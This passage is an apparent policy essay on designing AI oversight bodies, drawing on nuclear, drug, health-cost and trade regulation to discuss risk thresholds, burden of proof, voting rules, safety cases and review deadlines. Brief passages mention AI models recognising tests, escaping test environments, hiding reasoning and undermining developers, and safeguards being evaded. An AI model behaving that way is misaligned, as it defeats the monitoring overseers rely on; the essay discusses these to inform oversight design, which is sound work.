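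Under the NRC's first rule on changes to existing nuclear plants, from 1970, some official critics complained that the agency ignored old plants that needed improvement, and others that it ordered changes without regard to need or cost. A new rule in 1985 required the benefits of a change to justify its costs, unless the change was needed for adequate protection. But the NRC's explanation of the rule would have let the agency consider costs whenever it revised its view of what protection was adequate. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down for that reason, then upheld a clearer version in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

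Congress's auditors at the GAO had meanwhile found disagreement over which demands on a plant counted as changes. They wanted a designated official to impose each change, based on a documented analysis. Even with clearer rules, the boundary can move. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for the loss of power and cooling, and declared this necessary for adequate protection. It also ordered better instruments for pools of spent fuel, but exempted that order from the rule requiring it to justify costs.

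In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to abolish ALARA, the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", because operators complained that nobody could say what was "reasonable". *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) reports that the agency considered relying entirely on fixed limits but rejected the idea because the evidence does not support a threshold below which radiation is categorically safe. It proposed a "graded approach", in which precautions increase with the dose. Above 10% of a worker's annual limit, for example, an employer must monitor that worker's exposure.

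The proposal's rules for public exposure closely resemble HSE's three regions. An operator could skip the analysis for doses below a quarter of the annual limit, and would compare the costs and benefits of more protection for doses between that level and the limit. McDermott asks whether doses could creep towards the limits without ALARA. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, replied that the agency was only "removing the ambiguity". If the rule takes effect, records of workers' doses should eventually show who was right. Nobody could expect similar evidence after a comparable change to an AI developer's safety framework.

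### How NICE decides which medicines are worth the money

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which medicines the health service in England should pay for. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is one year of life in full health. If a new drug costs £12,000 more than the current treatment and adds 0.4 QALYs, the extra cost is £30,000 per QALY.

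According to NICE, the standard range has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY since April 2026. Under the old range of £20,000 to £30,000, committees normally recommended drugs that cost less than £20,000 per QALY. Between the two figures, they also considered factors such as innovation and the uncertainty of the evidence, according to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026). NICE has set out in advance how committees can depart from the range. For severe conditions, they can multiply the health gain by 1.2 or 1.7, and the higher multiplier makes the top of the current range equivalent to £59,500. Ultra-rare diseases have a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000.

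Evidence on consistency is better for NICE than for the other two regulators. In *NICE Committee Decisions and Reasoning Around Acceptable ICERs*, Kievit, Ackermann and colleagues examined 53 appraisals from the last year of the old range. Committees routinely stated and justified the cost per QALY they would accept, and the researchers found no clear differences between committees. Committees also did not start accepting higher figures when the government announced the increase, four months before it took effect.

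Bean, Monteil and Hewitt, in *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds*, compared 12 appraisals under the new range with 13 under the old one. Committees placed four of the 12 at the upper end or above it, and two of the 13. The samples are tiny, and because they include only drugs that NICE recommended, they can't show whether refusals were consistent. Consultancy employees wrote both studies.

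A larger 2015 study by Helen Dakin and colleagues found that committees were more generous than the official range implied. A drug's chance of rejection reached 50% only at about £40,000 per QALY. The committees' decisions were still fairly predictable, as cost-effectiveness alone predicted 82% of them.

Committees can also apply a limit consistently when the limit itself is wrong. Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the health service loses one QALY elsewhere for roughly every £13,000 it diverts to new treatments. On that estimate, a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY takes more than two years of healthy life from other patients for each year it gains. The fixed range also stayed the same for about 20 years while prices rose by well over half, so it became much stricter in real terms without anyone deciding that it should.

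Ministers, not NICE, decided on the 2026 increase. NICE could not act without a direction from the health secretary, and it argues that elected politicians should decide how much a tax-funded service spends. The health minister Merron (2026) told Parliament in *Prescription Drugs* that the increase was part of a trade deal with the United States. Leaving the value judgement to politicians gives it a democratic basis but also lets them change the figure for reasons unrelated to patients' health.

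### Designing overrides and expiry dates

British ministers can override a top official's objection that spending is poor value, but the official can require them to do so in writing. The minister then takes responsibility, the official must comply, and the government normally publishes the exchange and sends it to the national auditor. In 2015 an official objected to a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company. Ministers directed him to pay it, and the charity closed within weeks. The procedure did not prevent the mistake, but it made public that the ministers were responsible for it.

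An AI developer could adopt a similar arrangement. If the head of safety found that a model was over the limit, the chief executive could release it only after signing a direction that gave reasons and sending it to an outside body. Written reasons help even when the outside body knows less than the company. Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs* that American courts often cannot judge whether an expert agency was right, but they can check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not ones it made up afterwards.

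A direction to override the limit should cover one model and expire after a fixed time, so that a waiver for one release doesn't extend to later ones. The body should also count overrides. If a chief executive overrides the limit in 15 of 20 cases, either the limit is in the wrong place or the chief executive is too lenient, and the published reasons should help the body work out which.

Some requests to override a rule are objections to how the rule measures danger. Nieh calls exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable". The NRC has therefore proposed letting reactor designers show in other ways that they meet the purpose of some fixed numerical criteria, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. An oversight body for AI could likewise let a developer that fails a standard test offer other evidence of safety, on terms the body has set beforehand.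 Overrides would then be reserved for cases where someone wants to accept a risk the rule forbids.

Expiry dates force an oversight body to review old limits, but it matters a great deal what happens if the body doesn't act. Following a presidential order, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attached expiry dates to several regulations it considered obsolete. These will lapse automatically on 8 January 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026). The NRC treated a rule on aircraft crashes into reactors more carefully, withdrawing the original expiry date and later setting one of April 2027. It can extend that rule by up to five years after hearing from the public, as the American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* reports.

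If a limit on AI expired in this way, a deadlocked or understaffed body would remove a safeguard by doing nothing. It would be safer to keep the old limit in force until the body replaced it, and to put the expiry date on permissions. The expiry date could also apply only to the evidence behind a permission. Under the NRC's plans, a reactor site permit could last indefinitely, but the developer could rely on time-sensitive evidence, such as population data, only for a limited period. An approval for an AI model could similarly remain valid while its test results expired after six months, or sooner if someone found a new way around the safeguards.

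### What carries over to AI

HSE's figures would be hard to use for AI because nobody can measure the risks well enough. Suppose 50 frontier releases pass without serious harm. At the usual 95% confidence level, the risk could still be nearly 6% per release. It would take 149 releases without serious harm to show that the risk was below 2%, and 598 to show that it was below 0.5%. These calculations also assume that every release is equally risky, although each model is more capable than the last.

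Nuclear regulators also had to manage without a long record of major accidents. Engineers estimated the chance of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts that fail often enough to measure. The estimates were useful but uncertain. By the end of 2011, reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five had suffered severe meltdowns in three accidents. This was about one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, while a common target for existing plants was one per 10,000. The comparison is rough because the reactors differed greatly in design. AI has fewer parts with stable failure rates, and attackers adapt to its safeguards. However, escapes from test environments happen often enough to be counted, and developers could pool their records of them.

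HSE also considers it intolerable for a single industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. In the invented case, if a serious misuse could kill 50 people, even the lowest estimate of 0.5% would be 25 times that limit. A model with hundreds of millions of users may justify more risk than one chemical plant, but a developer that thinks so should have to explain why 25 times the limit is acceptable.

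The way NICE and the NRC structure their decisions carries over to AI better than their numbers do. A legislature could set the outer limits and the weight to give to safety, as ministers now do for NICE, and leave a specialist body to apply them. A rule like the NRC's first standard could make a few safeguards compulsory whatever they cost, such as protection against theft of model weights. To rely less on poor estimates, the body could define its limits partly by things it can observe, including whether outsiders have tested the safeguards.

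### The invented case in three zones

Suppose a body forbids any release with more than a 5% chance of serious misuse and allows any release below 0.1% with ordinary precautions. Between those limits, the developer must reduce the risk unless the cost is more than three times the expected benefit. If experts' estimates range from 0.5% to 2%, they all fall between the limits, so the experts can agree on which test applies without agreeing on a figure.

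Each figure in the table is three times the harm that a 60-day delay would avert if it removed all the risk. The delay would lose 1 unit of benefit, so the developer must wait wherever the figure is above 1.

| Weight given to a serious misuse | Probability 0.5% | Probability 1% | Probability 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 units | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 250 units | 3.75 | 7.5 | 15 |

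The delay clearly passed in only four of these nine cases under the expected-cost test, which compares the two sides without a multiple. With the multiple, it passes in eight. The experts' disagreement changes the result only for someone who gives a serious misuse a weight of 40.

People disagree even less when a lighter measure is available. Suppose again that the developer could supply only vetted customers for 60 days, which would remove 90% of the risk and lose 0.3 units. With a weight of either 40 or 100, vetted release passes the test at every probability in the experts' range, and the extra loss from a full delay is grossly disproportionate. Only someone who set the weight at 250 and the probability above about 0.93% would still insist on the full 60-day delay.

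Much of this agreement comes from the multiple of three, which is a value judgement. A critic who thinks delaying AI leads to deaths could call that multiple arbitrary. People would also still dispute whether vetting removes 90% of the risk. The body could partly test this by having outsiders pose as customers.

The upper limit could also bring back the argument about probability. If nine experts gave estimates within the range and a tenth put the chance of serious misuse at 6%, the tenth estimate would place the model in the forbidden zone. The body could use the average, the highest estimate, or the highest after discarding outliers. Because the model's release would depend on the method, the body should choose one before it sees any estimates.

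## Who must prove what, and how should members vote?

Even after a body has fixed its limits and its method of averaging, the evidence in some cases will be inconclusive. The side with the burden of proof loses those cases, and the standard of proof determines how strong its evidence must be to win. On a panel, the voting rule has a similar effect, since a tied vote has to mean either release or delay.

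### The same evidence with opposite results

In the invented case, the 60-day delay is worthwhile if the chance of serious misuse is above 1%. Suppose the body thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%, and that the side with the burden of proof must show it is more likely right than wrong. Neither side can do so, because the odds are even. The developer must therefore wait if it has to prove safety, but can release the model if an overseer has to prove danger.

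The cost of each mistake gives a reason to choose one rule over the other. Releasing the model when the figure is 2% does 2 units of expected harm to save 1 unit of benefit, so that mistake costs 1 unit. Delaying when the figure is 0.5% loses 1 unit to avert half a unit of harm, so it costs half a unit. If q is the probability that the true figure is 0.5%, release is better when

q × 0.5 > (1 − q) × 1

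which means when q is above two-thirds. The developer should therefore have the burden here, and should have to show odds of at least 2 to 1 in its favour. Criminal courts reason in a similar way. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which, taken literally, implies a standard of 10 in 11, or about 91%.

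A very strict standard can make the burden of proof impossible to meet. A developer with only its record as evidence would need about 300 harmless releases to show, at 95% confidence, that the risk per release was below 1%. An overseer could show at the same confidence that the risk was above 1% if one attack occurred within the first five releases, but only after it was too late to prevent that attack.

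### Proving safety and proving danger

American law has tried both rules. Since 1938, drug makers have had to show the government that new drugs are safe, and since 1962 that they work. But for chemicals already on the market, a 1976 law left the Environmental Protection Agency to justify any ban. After ten years of work, the agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that lighter measures would not be enough.

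The rule for drugs has drawbacks too. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Other researchers disputed how much of the fall the law caused. Patients seldom know when they would have benefited from a drug that never reached the market.

The burden of proof also affects what a developer tries to find out. If an overseer must prove danger, the developer is better off not running tests that could prove it. If the developer must prove safety, it has a reason to run those tests, though it may still be tempted to report only the good results.

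Capability thresholds often shift the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In the invented case, the safety staff must argue for a delay because the model scored 48%, but at 52% the developer would have to argue for release. A four-point difference is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is, so the body should not use it to decide who has to produce all the evidence.

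In some of its own decisions, OpenAI has put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet, and assessed each workload before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its November proposal for the whole industry would also put the burden on developers, and the first threshold would focus on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports.

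Some critics want a much higher standard. The security researcher Sean Heelan complained that OpenAI treats training as something that must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He would allow training only with a guarantee that models won't interfere with other people's systems. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi replied that some expected damage is acceptable if it is limited and OpenAI can pay for it, but that unlimited damage may be very different. That seems right, and suggests the standard should rise with the severity of the worst plausible outcome.

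### What a safety case must contain

A developer with the burden of proof needs a way to set out its evidence. Engineers in other dangerous industries use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

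According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case needs objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope within which it holds. In the invented case, the objective might be to keep the chance of serious misuse below 1%. The developer could argue that the model can't complete an attack by itself and that filters would stop most people who tried to use it for one. Its evidence would include the score of 48% and the results of outsiders' attempts to get past the filters. The scope would cover only use through the developer's servers, since the argument would fail if someone stole the weights.

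The scope of a safety case is harder to define for AI than for an oil platform. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers draw a boundary around the system, state the conditions in which it will operate, and usually consider harm from intended use, not from deliberate attacks. But a developer worried about cyberattacks can't leave out deliberate misuse. It is also unclear where to draw the boundary around an agent that can break into another company's computers.

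On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The proposal covers technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should set limits that block a run if a model recognises tests too often, and should store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. The operating practices include recording dissent and getting approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The guidelines do not cover internal use or release. By November, OpenAI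 reported that it had introduced safety cases and that these and other new requirements were slowing its releases.

All three people who approve a run work for OpenAI, so the company decides whether its own argument is convincing. thezvi lists four claims in the argument that an outside group, Apollo Research, will assess: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers, that tough tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. These claims are closely connected, because if a model could hide its reasoning, the absence of known attempts would be much weaker evidence.

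### What a skilled author can argue

People who write safety cases usually want to proceed, and a skilled writer can argue for almost any conclusion. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left roughly 40% of the hazards open. He recommended calling such documents "risk cases".

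A convincing safety case is strong evidence only if it would be hard to write one for an unsafe model. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the author can write a convincing case for 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones. Reading a convincing case then raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to only 54%. If the author could do so for only 20% of unsafe models, the chance would rise to 83%. The developer in the invented case needs a two-thirds chance of safety, so only the second kind of case would be good enough. Nobody seems to know which kind AI developers write. An oversight body could find out by giving its reviewers cases for models with deliberately planted faults.

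*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that asking people to argue for safety may encourage motivated reasoning. But it quotes Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking among researchers. He learned from working on them that a fault can be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. For example, 10,000 tests would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, but a model that does a million tasks a day would have that fault about ten times a day.

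Westover (2026), at the AI Futures Project, makes a more serious criticism. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. It argues that reviewers would have to make unprincipled judgements under pressure to let work continue, and that companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Westover also thinks that blocking only dangerous deployments may come too late, like braking only when a car is near the edge of a cliff. OpenAI's proposal partly answers the point about timing because it applies during training. If no compelling case is possible, a strict body would refuse every dangerous model, but Westover worries that real bodies won't be strict.

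An oversight body can make lenient decisions harder to reach. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require anyone who claims that a system is safe to state what would show it to be unsafe. They would also set a review's required steps before it begins. The body could also pay a second team to use the same evidence to write the strongest case that the system is dangerous.

### Hormones in beef

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has long ruled on disputes over safety and trade. Its members may restrict food imports to protect health, but they must generally base the restriction on a scientific assessment of the risk. In EC–Hormones, the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones.

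The panel that first heard the case put the burden of proof on Europe, whose ban was stricter than international food standards. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body reversed that part of the decision, ruling that choosing a stricter standard did not by itself shift the burden to Europe. The complaining countries had to present enough evidence to suggest that the ban broke the rules before Europe had to answer.

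The judges would neither redo Europe's scientific assessment nor accept it without question. They did not require an assessment to put a number on the risk, and they allowed a government to rely on a respectable minority of scientists. Europe still lost, because its general studies linked the hormones to cancer but did not examine residues in beef from treated cattle. One expert had suggested that out of every million women, about 110,000 would get breast cancer and perhaps one of those cases would come from such beef. The judges found this insufficient because he had not based it on research into that specific risk.

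WTO rules also let a government act provisionally on the information it has when the evidence is insufficient for a proper assessment, but it must seek more information and review the measure within a reasonable time. The Appellate Body held that a general appeal to precaution could not replace these duties. Europe had not called its original ban provisional, but after paying for new studies, it made the ban provisional for five of the six hormones in 2003.

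In a related ruling in 2008, the Appellate Body told judges to ask whether coherent reasoning and respectable science supported a government's assessment, rather than whether it was correct. It also objected that the panel had consulted two experts who had helped produce the international assessments Europe disputed. It did not settle whether the revised ban was lawful. The United States and Europe made a deal on beef imports the next year, and Europe kept the ban.

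If the same rules applied to AI, a developer challenging a regulator's 60-day delay would first have to show a defect in the regulator's reasons. The regulator could rely on a respectable expert who put the chance of misuse at 2%, without proving that the expert was right. But it would need an assessment of the developer's model, not just a general study showing that AI helps hackers. If it lacked one, it could order a provisional delay while it ran the missing tests. The comparison supports deference to public regulators much better than deference to developers, because a government answers to its voters for the level of protection it chooses, while a developer would be choosing a level of risk for other people.

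### Two reviewers

In 1986 the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations in which every reviewer must approve a project with those in which one approval is enough. Suppose two reviewers judge independently, and each approves 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. If both must approve, 81% of safe models pass (0.9 × 0.9), and so do 4% of unsafe ones (0.2 × 0.2). If one approval is enough, a model fails only when both reviewers reject it, so 99% of safe models pass (1 − 0.1 × 0.1), as do 36% of unsafe ones (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

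The better rule depends on how common unsafe models are and how harmful each mistake is. Requiring both approvals blocks 18 more of every 100 safe models and stops 32 more of every 100 unsafe ones. If half of all models are unsafe, requiring both is better whenever a wrongful release is more than 0.56 times as harmful as a wrongful delay. In the invented case, it is twice as harmful. If only one model in ten is unsafe, requiring both is better only when a wrongful release is more than about five times as harmful.

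Reviewers who read the same summary from the developer may miss the same fault. Suppose that half the time the second reviewer reaches the same verdict as the first, and otherwise judges independently.

| Rule | Safe models passed, independent | Unsafe models passed, independent | Safe models passed, half shared | Unsafe models passed, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 81% | 4% | 85.5% | 12% |
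| One approval is enough | 99% | 36% | 94.5% | 28% |

When both must approve, three times as many unsafe models now get through. If the reviewers always agreed, the second would add nothing.

Arguments can share a flaw in the same way. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes an earlier idea of resting a safety case on three largely independent arguments, and says it is currently "not that workable". If three independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, all three will fail only 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 2% chance of a flaw that undermines all three, such as the model being able to recognise tests, they will all fail at least 2% of the time.

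A body can keep its reviewers more independent by having one run separate tests and asking each to write down a verdict before they talk. They should still talk afterwards, because one may know about a failed test that the other never saw. Reviewers may also become careless if each expects the other to catch mistakes.

### Majorities and vetoes

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published what became the standard argument for majority voting. According to his jury theorem, if every member is equally likely to be right, and more likely right than wrong, a majority is right more often than any one member. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 84% of the time, and in a group of eleven, 92%.

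The theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer, that members vote for what they believe, and that they make their mistakes independently. If members are usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often. For example, a majority of five people who are each right 40% of the time is right only 32% of the time. The theorem is also little help in deciding whether a serious misuse should count as 40 units or 250, since members may disagree about that without anyone being mistaken.

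The next table uses five independent reviewers with the same error rates as before.

| Votes needed for release | Safe models passed | Unsafe models passed |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five (majority) | 99.1% | 5.8% |
| Four of five (supermajority) | 91.9% | 0.7% |
| Five of five (any member can veto) | 59.0% | 0.03% |

If half of all models are unsafe, requiring four votes is better than requiring three when a wrongful release is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful delay. Requiring all five is better than requiring four only when a wrongful release is more than about 51 times as bad. In the invented case it is twice as bad, so the body should require four votes.

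A veto may also stop fewer unsafe models than the table suggests. In a 1998 study of unanimous juries, the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer pointed out that one member's objection changes the result only if everyone else has approved. If the odds were even at the start and the other four reviewers judged honestly, the odds that the model is safe are now 51 to 1, even counting the fifth reviewer's doubts. The fifth might sensibly approve. But if all five reason this way, their doubts will have little effect on the result.

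Vetoes work better when members check different things. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the example of a rocket launch, where any station can hold the countdown with a "no-go". A controller who finds a leaking fuel tank shouldn't give way because the colleague watching the engines is satisfied. Likewise, someone responsible for containing an AI model should be able to hold a training run if the sandbox fails a test, whatever the other reviewers think of the model's behaviour.

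thezvi would like many veto points at different levels, including the board and technical staff as well as the three senior people in OpenAI's proposal. This would help if senior managers share a blind spot. But if six people with separate vetoes each wrongly refuse 10% of safe runs, only 53% of safe runs will go ahead. Limiting each veto to a stated subject would reduce the number of wrongful refusals.

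### When the vote is tied

Under the usual rules for meetings, a tied motion fails. A tied vote therefore blocks a release if the motion was to approve it, but allows the release if the motion was to delay it. Whoever drafts the motion could decide the case, so the body's charter should specify whether a tie means release or delay.

The two independent reviewers disagree about 18% of safe models and 32% of unsafe ones, so a split vote is evidence that a model is unsafe. If a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the vote, a split lowers the chance that it is safe to 36%. That is below the two-thirds needed in the invented case, so a tie should lead to delay. If only one model in ten is unsafe, a model that splits the reviewers still has about an 84% chance of being safe. Release is then the better default unless a wrongful release is more than about five times as bad as a wrongful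 delay.

The body should also consider which decision it can reverse. It can end a delay at its next meeting, but nobody can recall published weights, so a tie over publishing them should mean delay. The argument is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it. A tie over withdrawing a model already in use is harder to settle, because hospitals or other customers may depend on it.

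Any default outcome gives the side it favors a reason to prevent a decision. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments. A government that lost before a panel could then keep its trade restriction by appealing to a body that could not hear the case. On an AI oversight body, an empty seat can help a model's opponents if a tie or missing quorum delays release, or the developer if it allows release. The body should therefore have substitute members and a fixed date for a second vote.

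## Can review keep up with AI development?

A fixed date for a vote stops members from stalling, but it can also rush them into a bad decision. It also doesn't help members who can't tell what the model does. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat lack of time and lack of understanding as separate problems. Developers may build systems faster than anyone can check them, which the paper calls a choice, since developers could allow more time. They may also build systems too capable for anyone to explain, and extra time may not solve that.

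### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Some of the best evidence on rushed safety reviews comes from American drug regulation. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised to decide most applications by a target date, which was six months after submission for urgent drugs and twelve months, later ten, for others. No law required the FDA to meet the date for any particular drug, but the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed too many.

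In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They reported that 14% of the near-deadline drugs later left the market for safety reasons or needed a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label, compared with 3% of the rest.

The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. One official added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted that he had left out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's records also had errors. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

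Those percentages come to roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so small corrections matter. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to about 4. The two sides also seem to have sorted the drugs differently, because 88 out of 314 is not a vast majority.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a larger follow-up, makes the result more believable. It showed that deadlines changed when the FDA acted. Once urgent drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992, and when the deadline for other drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak moved too. Among 337 drugs, those approved in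 the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, after adjusting for factors such as the disease treated and the company's experience.

The researchers got similar results when they compared drugs approved near a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, which is evidence against the explanation that the near-deadline drugs were simply harder to judge. Other researchers later found a smaller effect, with safety problems about 1.9 times as frequent after a near-deadline approval. They also found fewer problems among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, which suggests that a quick review of an easy case does no harm. A survey of the research, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, calls the connection a "potential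 link". That is a fair description of the size of the harm, but the peaks are hard to explain without the deadlines.

Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest that the last steps of a review, such as deciding what the label should warn about and how doctors should manage known risks, suffered most. Officials had a reason to hurry those steps, because a missed deadline is obvious immediately, while a bad approval may not be discovered for years.

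### What the earlier delays cost

Congress had good reasons to want faster decisions. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained more about how long the FDA took to approve drugs than about its rejections. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the deadlines were not the only cause of the drop.

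If a drug prevents 500 deaths a year, approving it 14 months sooner prevents about 580 deaths. Suppose the deadline caused the whole gap in the corrected figures, and so added 10 percentage points to the chance of a severe safety problem. Such problems would then have to kill more than 5,800 people each, on average, to cancel the gain. For a drug that prevents five deaths a year, 58 would be enough. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall, although they link the later safety problems to tens of thousands of extra hospital stays, bad reactions and deaths.

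The same comparison suggests that an overseer of AI should review some models faster than others. A model that helps doctors find new treatments may deserve a fast review with many staff, while one that improves slightly on its predecessor can wait.

### A 30-day review of a model

The voluntary American review under Executive Order 14409 lasts at most 30 days. If its officials behave like the FDA's, they will reach many of their conclusions in the last few days and rush the work they have left until then. That work could include deciding which customers should get the model first and what to tell them about its weaknesses.

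The comparison with FDA drug review is rough. Officials under the order can't block a model, and they don't lose fees if they are late. A developer can also repair a model on its own servers more easily than a drug company can change a pill. But 30 days is about a sixth of the time the FDA allows for its most urgent drugs, and the FDA receives the results of finished clinical trials, while an AI reviewer has to run many of the tests.

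A body could reduce the rush while keeping the deadline. It could start the review period only when the developer has handed over everything on a published list, and rerun the affected tests if the developer changes the model on day 20. It could also finish testing by day 20 and keep the last ten days for discussion. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds a way around the filters on day 27 has only three days to learn how many kinds of attack it allows. The body should also publish how many of its reviews end in the final three days. If most do, its deadline is probably too short or its staff too small.

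### Silence at the deadline

Some reviews won't be finished in time, and the rules should specify what happens then. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the company's evidence unconvincing and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Late in 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. If Kelsey had been busier or less stubborn, American pharmacies would have been selling it by then. The next year, Congress changed the law to require FDA approval before a new drug could be sold.

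An unfinished review may be evidence that a model is unsafe. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, and reviewers finish on time for 90% of safe models but only 60% of unsafe ones, because unsafe models raise more questions. About 31% of the models with unfinished reviews are then unsafe. In the invented case, where the two possible risks are 0.5% and 2%, delay becomes the better choice when the chance that a model is unsafe reaches one in three. An unfinished review would raise that chance from 10% to about 31%, just below the threshold. If reviews run late only because the body lacks staff, an unfinished review is not evidence about the model's safety.

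Treating silence as approval also rewards a developer for answering questions slowly. But if silence counts as refusal, a body can block a model without giving a reason or even reviewing it. De Mooy proposes letting the developer release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. American merger law works similarly. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They can then go ahead unless officials have asked in writing for more information, which extends the wait. Officials make such requests for only a small share of mergers, and they can still sue over a merger they let through.

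That seems a good model for AI systems that stay on the developer's servers. Officials should be able to extend the deadline once, for a fixed period, and only if they name a question they cannot yet answer. When that period ends, a named official should have to decide. Developers should need explicit approval before they publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. In both cases, developers should be barred from advertising the government's silence as a finding that their model is safe.

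### Time to build and time to check

A deadline limits how long a review may take, but someone also has to track whether developers are getting further ahead of their reviewers. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish two numbers for every new generation of its models. "Time to build" runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. "Time to check" is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review. Before starting the review, the team must decide what it will cover, including what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it to do, and what remains unexplained.

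The paper avoids the phrase "time to understand" because understanding, unlike a check, may never be finished. It uses "review debt" to mean the questions about one model that are still open when the developer trains or releases the next. In the following hypothetical example, a developer finishes a new model every four months and each review takes six months.

| Model | Ready for release | Review ends with one team | Review ends with two teams |
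|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 4 | Month 10 | Month 10 |
| Second | Month 8 | Month 16 | Month 14 |
| Third | Month 12 | Month 22 | Month 18 |
| Fourth | Month 16 | Month 28 | Month 22 |

Hiring more reviewers can clear a backlog without making each review faster. With one team, the wait for a completed review grows from six months to twelve. A second team keeps the wait from growing, but every review still ends two months after the next model is ready.

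The developer would therefore also publish in advance a rule on what it must finish before the next major step. The rule might require it to complete certain tests, investigate serious incidents, and either answer each open question or explicitly accept the uncertainty. In the example, a developer with two review teams might promise not to train its third model until the review of the first was complete, which would delay training from month 8 to month 10.

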